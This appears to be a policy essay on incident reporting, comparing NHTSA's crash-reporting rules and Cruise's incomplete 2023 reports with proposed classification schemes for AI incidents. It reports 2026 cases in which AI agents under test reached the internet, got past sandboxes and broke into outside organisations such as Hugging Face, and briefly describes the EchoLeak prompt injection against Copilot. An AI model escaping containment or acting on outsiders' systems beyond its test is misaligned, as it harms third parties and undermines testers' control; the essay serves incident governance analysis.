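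Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. A company must report a crash once it learns of it from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story. An operator that monitors its own fleet learns of almost every crash, but a company whose software runs in customers' cars may learn of one late or never. The order names comma.ai, whose openpilot software drivers install in their own cars. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot over five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

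These differences make the totals misleading. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance. But 2,615 of the automated-driving reports will concern lesser damage that driver-assistance companies do not have to report. Without those reports, automated driving has the smaller total, and neither total measures risk per mile.

The public may also be unable to find out what happened in a particular crash. A company can ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating within its intended limits, and the written narrative. NHTSA still sees the full narrative, but the public may see only a marker in its place. The narrative was also the part of the form that Cruise left incomplete.

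### The crash at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

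Most of what is known about Cruise's response comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in the company's online incident room that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise began briefing officials later that day.

Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car for the first impact, and executives were preoccupied with correcting them. The executives were right about the Nissan, whose driver the police found most at fault. But Cruise had in effect classified the event as a human driver's hit-and-run. That was accurate for the first collision but left out what Cruise's own car did afterwards. Anthropic made a milder version of this error in July 2026, when it emphasised the open connection more than what its models did once they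 were outside.

In its meetings with officials on October 3, Cruise planned to show a 45-second video without explaining it. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging when briefing NHTSA and the DMV. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption, noticed at once that the car had moved again, and asked about it.

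### Two reports without the dragging

The one-day report to NHTSA was due that day. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal drafted a narrative that ended with the collision, and senior colleagues approved it. The paralegal told the reviewers he had not known about the dragging. Some employees later argued that they had to describe only the collision and could leave out the dragging, but this is hard to defend because the form covered post-crash details.

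Haste might excuse Cruise's first report, but it doesn't excuse the ten-day update. Before filing the update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no medical news. The paralegal took this as an answer to the whole question and reported that there were no updates. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on November 3, after GM had urged it to. Today's rules would have given Cruise five days for the first report and would not have required a second on a fixed schedule, but more time would not have helped because Cruise already had the information.

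NHTSA received the full video on October 3, so Cruise did not withhold the evidence altogether. But a regulator that reviews thousands of reports relies on each report's written narrative to decide which videos to watch.

The DMV also had a form with a narrative section, but Cruise did not file it. Cruise understood the form to cover only cars operating under a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. If Cruise was right, California would get a written account of a collision during a test but not of the same collision in a taxi service open to the public.

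### The cost of the crash and the cost of the account

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on two grounds. One was that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. The other was that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety. Most of the other consequences were clearly tied to either the car's behaviour or the failure to disclose, but not both.

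| Consequence | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| NHTSA defect investigation, October 2023 | The cars' behaviour around pedestrians |
| Suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 | Both |
| Recall of 950 driving systems, November 2023 | The software's response to a collision |
| $112,500 to the state utilities commission | The incomplete account |
| $1.5 million to NHTSA, September 2024 | The incomplete account |
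| $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | The incomplete account |

If Cruise had given a full account, it would still have faced the investigation and probably the recall. It might also have lost its permits, since the DMV's safety reason for suspending them did not depend on Cruise's account. But the DMV had the full video by October 13, told Cruise on October 16 that it felt misled, and suspended the permits eight days later, which suggests that the incomplete account made suspension more likely. Cruise was fined about $2.1 million in all for the incomplete account, and none of that was for the injury.

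NHTSA's *Consent Order* also shows that Cruise had omitted details from four earlier reports, all about low-speed crashes without serious injury. Cruise added the details after reviewing its reports. The order required Cruise to report its mileage by postcode, its software updates and its known traffic violations. NHTSA can therefore collect the figures that its general data lack, but in this case it did so only after Cruise had broken the rules.

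The criminal case against Cruise concerned a false record, and Joseph Sullivan's conviction over Uber's data breach similarly concerned information a federal agency had not been given. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case against Cruise for three years if the company cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

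### A review paid for by its subject

Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

That conclusion fits poorly with Cruise's later criminal settlement, in which the company accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. A company may admit to more in a settlement than prosecutors could prove at trial, so the admission doesn't establish what individual employees intended. But the law firm had not interviewed the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at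 length but included nothing about GM's.

Even so, the review covered much of what the outside investigation at OpenAI left out. It traced who knew what, hour by hour, and who approved each report. The engineering consultancy Exponent separately examined why the car had moved. Prosecutors counted the review's published findings in Cruise's favour when they agreed to defer the case.

### Lighter or stricter reporting in 2026

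In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on continuing the order for another three years, and received 14. Most supported keeping it, but many wanted changes.

The case for lighter reporting is that reports cost companies money and some are of little use. One commenter wanted to exempt Level 2 systems entirely, but NHTSA refused because reports on those systems had led to numerous investigations. It defended the exceptions for minor damage, however, saying that "fender benders" seldom give it anything to act on. The 2025 changes helped cut NHTSA's estimate of the industry's annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The remaining work costs about $2.4 million a year across roughly 110 companies, or about $22,000 each on average, so cost is a weak argument for cutting reporting much further.

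Consumer Reports argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reporting remains essential as the technology changes. Suppose an automated car keeps stopping for no reason and other drivers keep bumping into it. If each bump causes $1,000 of damage or less and nothing more serious, the company does not have to report any of them, even though together they would point to a fault. NHTSA accepts that a stationary car can contribute to a crash, but relies on complaints and news reports to find the minor cases.

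NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work. Aviation has near-miss reporting, but near collisions between aircraft are rare and fairly easy to define. Cars often brake hard to avoid one another, so a similar rule for roads would need a much narrower definition to keep the number of reports manageable for the agency.

The strongest evidence for requiring reports on more than crashes came from NHTSA itself. In July 2026, its head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, no report is due, even if the patient dies. When NHTSA investigated Cruise in 2023, two of the four incidents it cited had come to light only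 on social media.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the federal government was also working on safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. NHTSA plans to make the reporting order a permanent regulation. Until it does, the duty to report depends on an order that expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews it.

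## Proposals for a shared classification of AI incidents

NHTSA's crash reports have gaps, but every company that files one uses the same form and the same definition of a reportable crash. AI developers have no common form. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026) found that AI still lacked a standardised way to classify incidents and a widely adopted system for collecting near misses. There are many proposals, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that their designs and policy goals differ and sometimes conflict.

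### The OECD's definitions and form

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event is a hazard if such harm was only plausible. The definition includes the development of AI systems, so it covers tests of unreleased models, which the EU AI Act may not cover because of its research exemption.

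*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields based on these definitions. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, the submitter's details, the AI system's relation to the incident, the severity and the type of harm. The names of the system and its developer are optional, which makes sense because anyone may submit the form and a victim may not know them. Hugging Face could have completed the mandatory fields on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, though it would probably have attributed the attack to intentional misuse.

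A submitter can select more than one answer for how the AI system was related to the incident, including direct cause, human error and misuse. Anthropic's break-ins could therefore be recorded as both caused directly by Claude and the result of human error. The optional fields include the system's level of autonomy and any interaction between several AI systems, which would apply to the message board that OpenAI's agents built. But the form has no field for whether an agent passed a barrier, whether its testers meant it to have internet access, what its scope was or which safeguards were on. A submitter could put all of this in the description, but researchers would then struggle to search or count it.

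The form's severity options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. It refers to earlier OECD work for these levels and has no procedure like the one in INES for rating a near miss by the safeguards that remained.

The OECD's public monitor labels news stories automatically, and its labels for the Hugging Face break-in are inconsistent. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed the break-in as an incident because it had disrupted critical infrastructure. It is doubtful that a site for sharing AI models fits that description, and harm to property would have been easier to defend. Five weeks later, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) classed a story about a new OpenAI feature as a hazard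 because no harm had occurred, although the summary on the same page described a model that had disrupted Hugging Face's operations.

By early September the monitor had at least six entries that mentioned the break-in. One of them, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), combined it with the Anthropic and Meta cases. Someone who counted entries would count the break-in several times and miss that one entry covered three companies.

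### How the AI Incident Database handles disputed events

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, and human editors decide what goes into it. It defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. *Incident 1604* gathers 12 reports on the Hugging Face break-in, and its title uses the word "reportedly" to describe what the models did. The entry lists OpenAI as the developer and deployer, and also as a victim, presumably because the agents had compromised its own systems too. Both companies' statements are attached as responses.

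Dated editor's notes keep early accounts from going out of date by adding what people learned later, such as the nearly one million shortened links that the agents created for the attack. The OECD's July 21 entry reported that nobody had stolen customer data. By August, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) listed five customer datasets among the things the agents had reached. The agents may have reached this data without stealing it, but someone who read only the OECD entry would not know that the question had come up.

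The editors still have to decide what counts as one incident. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists three entries for Anthropic's July disclosure, one for each model, but a single entry for AISI's test, which involved two developers' models and 19 unsanctioned actions. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem, asking whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments.

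The database hosts several sets of categories, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that 214 incidents had been classified under one of them, a taxonomy of harms. Another, which covers technical causes, lets an editor mark each cause as "known" or "potential". In July, Anthropic could have listed the open connection as a known cause and misalignment as a potential one, and would then have had less to retract in September.

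### Fields for near misses and causes

The OECD's "hazard" includes both attacks that narrowly failed and faults that nobody has yet triggered. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, separates the two. It defines a near miss as an event in which only luck or someone's intervention prevented harm, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction. It reserves "hazard" for an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event.

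Their proposal would require companies to report incidents and near misses, but reporting hazards would usually be voluntary. Irregular's open connection was a hazard until an agent used it. If Irregular had noticed the fault before then, it could have fixed the connection without reporting it, and nothing would have prompted other testing companies to check their own networks.

Dixon and Frase also want companies to report the safeguards and policies that were in place, which the OECD's form leaves out. They separate technical causes from others, such as weak governance or deliberate abuse. For severity, they list seven factors, including how many people the system exposed to harm, how long the harm lasted and whether it can be remedied.

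Ezell and colleagues focus on causes and divide each of their three stages further. The system factors are training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. The contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. The cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide well or carry out an action properly. Anthropic's January incident would need entries at all three stages: scaffolding that ignored the model's attempts to stop, an unintended internet connection, and a decision to enter a stranger's machine.

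It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an agent misunderstood something or made a bad decision, a distinction close to the one between a mistake and misalignment. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in a malicious email could make Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish these instructions from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them and obeyed anyway. The public advisories do not include the records needed to tell which happened. Even an agent's written reasoning may not be enough to tell, as Anthropic learned from its own incidents.

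Ezell and colleagues therefore propose two levels of disclosure. The incident report would include the exact model version, a description of the agent's tools and, where possible, redacted logs. Developers would keep complete logs and records of changes to the model, and give them to investigators on request. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period, extended if an investigation follows, and mention Anthropic's 30-day default for customers' data as a similar practice. Thirty days would be far too short for test records. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, and in Dallas the FAA had destroyed some of the radar data by the time investigators wanted it.

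### The 2026 tests side by side

The table below describes each event without assigning it a category. The Anthropic row covers the three break-ins disclosed in July, and "safeguards" means the developers' classifiers.

| Test | Barrier passed | Internet access intended | Scope stated | Human direction | Safeguards active | Model released | Third party affected | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
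| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | To attack assigned software | No | Mostly not | Yes | Private code copied |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | To attack fictional targets | No | Two of three | Yes | User data copied, account deleted |
| AISI | No | Yes | Partly | To attack a simulated network | No | Yes, one by invitation | Yes | None found |

The tests hardly differ in human direction or safeguards. In each one, people told agents to attack something other than the eventual victim, and the filters were off. Those two facts distinguish the tests from the espionage campaign run through Claude Code. The tests differ from one another mainly in whether the agent got past a barrier, whether anyone had meant it to be online, and whether it caused harm.

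None of the four proposals has a field for whether internet access was intended, although OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would each have given an answer different from the one "escape" suggests to most readers. Ezell and colleagues come closest, because they want developers to record how an agent gained access to each tool, for example with the developer's credentials or by creating its own account. That would cover both OpenAI's shared login and the accounts that Mythos 5 opened on GitHub, but an investigator would still have to ask the testers what they had meant to allow.

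The proposals all include the affected parties and the type of harm in a report, but they classify an event with no harm, such as AISI's test, differently. It is a hazard under the OECD's definition, a near miss that companies must report under CSET's proposal, and an incident in the AI Incident Database. A researcher who added up counts from the three sources without checking their definitions would get a meaningless total.

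"Model released" also needs a date, because a developer may test a model before its release and disclose an incident from the test afterwards. The tested version may also differ from the one that customers get. Recording the exact version, as Ezell and colleagues request, would help, but the version is optional in the OECD's form.

### From one escape to five

Two more disclosures followed AISI's within days. On August 5, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a test. In *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Moon (2026) attributed the model's internet access to a blunder by Meta's testing partner, again Irregular. Meta said in a statement that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). This seems to describe how the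 model attacked its victim, without showing that it broke out of anything.

The next day, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had escaped a test environment that AISI had built, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Frontier Security warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributed the event to a configuration flaw that let the model reach the internet. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* compared Kimi K3 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but noted that Kimi K3 had not hacked any outside website or service.

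*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reported disagreement about whether the fault lay with the model's guardrails, the sandbox's configuration or the containment of agents more generally. Exceptional hacking skill is an unlikely explanation, because a preliminary assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) had found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent leading models.

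With these two cases added, the number of escapes depends on which fact from the table defines one.

| Definition of an escape | Which disclosures count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| An agent got past a barrier | OpenAI, arguably Moonshot | 1 or 2 |
| An agent got online when its testers meant it to be offline | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot | 4 |
| An agent got into an outsider's system | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, arguably AISI | 3 or 4 |
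| An agent acted outside the test in a way its testers did not want | All five | 5 |

The Moonshot incident is a borderline case for the first definition. If the sandbox blocked most routes and Kimi K3 found a gap, the model got past a barrier. If the flaw left the connection open, the case resembles Anthropic's. The AISI incident is borderline for the third definition because the agent briefly reached the isolated environment where a suspicious developer had run the agent's code.

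News organisations also counted incidents differently. On August 5, Constantin (2026), in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, counted at least four disclosures of escaping agents in a month, all involving OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta's case as the third in recent weeks in which a model had improperly accessed another company. Both counts can be right, since one includes AISI's test and the other apparently does not.

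The total depends on the unit of counting as much as on the definition. If each of Anthropic's four break-ins counts separately, the total under the second definition rises from four to seven. Accepting Irregular's argument that its customers had disclosed a single underlying issue would lower the total again. All of these totals leave out most of what happened in 2026, since OpenAI alone has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. The AI Incident Database has entries for some other OpenAI cases, including an agent that reportedly got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal during a research task.

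### Facts first or categories first

One approach to reporting is to collect the facts first and assign a category later. The best argument for it is Anthropic's July account, in which most of the facts held up but the category did not. Hugging Face's first guess about its attacker was also wrong. A form that required a cause on the first day would have recorded both errors, and the organisations might then have felt obliged to defend them.

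Supporters of fixed categories can reply that without a rule set in advance, the company involved decides which events deserve a report, and it may choose not to report an event at all. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The proposal draws on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research.

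Fixed categories would also help on-call staff. If a rule had listed "an agent enters a network outside its test" as a reportable event, OpenAI's staff would not have had to decide on June 27 whether to report it. The company would have had to notify someone two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

But such a rule works only if its writers foresee the event, and California's lawmakers did not foresee the Hugging Face break-in. Sidhu and colleagues warn that categories tied to one technology become outdated. A scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Fixed categories also give companies a reason to choose the label that carries no duty, as Uber did when it described a theft as research. And if AI providers write their own definitions, they can make them narrow.

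Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions of "incident" from taxonomies of causes or harms, which resolves much of this dispute. Definitions create obligations, so conflicting ones cause friction and regulators must eventually reconcile them. Several taxonomies can coexist because they only describe incidents. A law could therefore define in advance which events trigger obligations and leave the cause open.

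The comparison of the 2026 tests suggests that an effect on a third party would make a good trigger. All three tests affected a third party, whereas only one agent passed a barrier and only two tests caused known harm. A rule that covered both unauthorised actions against outsiders and internet access that testers had not intended would have caught all five disclosures. People could apply either condition without judging what the model believed or who was at fault.

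Such a broad trigger would produce many reports, some of them trivial, so a regulator would need a second threshold to decide which to investigate. In aviation, that threshold depends on the probability of an accident and the weight of the aircraft. A reporting duty also cannot start until somebody notices the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They discuss monitoring only for systems already in use, not for tests like those of 2026.

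### Who could classify an incident

Whoever assigns the cause needs evidence that usually sits in several organisations.

| Classifier | Evidence it usually has | What it would still need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts, the model, training records | The tester's network settings | It sells the model |
| Tester | Prompts, network settings, often transcripts | Access to the model's internals and training records | It set up the test |
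| Regulator | What companies report | Transcripts, model access, technical staff | Its own rules may have failed |
| Independent investigator | Nothing at first | All of the above, plus interviews and legal powers | It depends on others for access |

Developers can start investigating an incident immediately, and they know their models best. Ezell and colleagues caution that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have little incentive to share some of their findings. Anthropic's September revision was an exception, but outsiders could not have forced the company to make it.

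A tester can disclose an incident that the developer has not, as Frontier Security did with Kimi K3. Researchers' access also depends on how a company releases its model. Because Kimi K3 is publicly available, researchers with the transcripts could rerun the test from different points, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but they could not examine how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators of closed models supervised access at the developer's offices or special software connections that expose parts of the model. Investigators would need the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident. The outside researchers at OpenAI did not have this kind of access to the model that led the attack.

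### Proposals for an independent investigator

Dixon and Frase want the United States to establish an independent investigative agency. CSET explains that the agency would uncover information not apparent when a company first reports an incident. That would suit cases such as Anthropic's, in which the important evidence came from weeks of experiments. The agency would need the power to demand transcripts and question staff if it were to go further than the researchers OpenAI invited.

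Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, blamed the OpenAI incident on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful behaviour. Khanna told Mission Local that a federal AI Safety Institute should regulate the method. Such an institute could require changes that an investigator could only recommend. But if it also investigated incidents, it might have to judge whether its own rules had contributed to them, which is why aviation has separate bodies for regulation and investigation.

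Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a proposal published in 2024 by the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, called Britain's lack of an incident reporting system a concerning gap in its AI regulation, and pointed to the authorities that collect and investigate incidents in aviation and medicine. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued for governing advanced AI through technically credible institutions, with AISI as the leading example. AISI has expertise that a new agency would take years to build. But the article appeared in July, before AISI disclosed that its own test had gone wrong. An investigator housed in AISI could not credibly examine AISI's tests, and would need legal powers that AISI lacks.

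Incidents can cross borders, as when agents from OpenAI, an American company, took over a German wiki. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, while each country responds under its own laws. In the wiki case, shared criteria could have settled when American and European authorities should consult each other, but each authority would still have needed its own powers to obtain OpenAI's transcripts.
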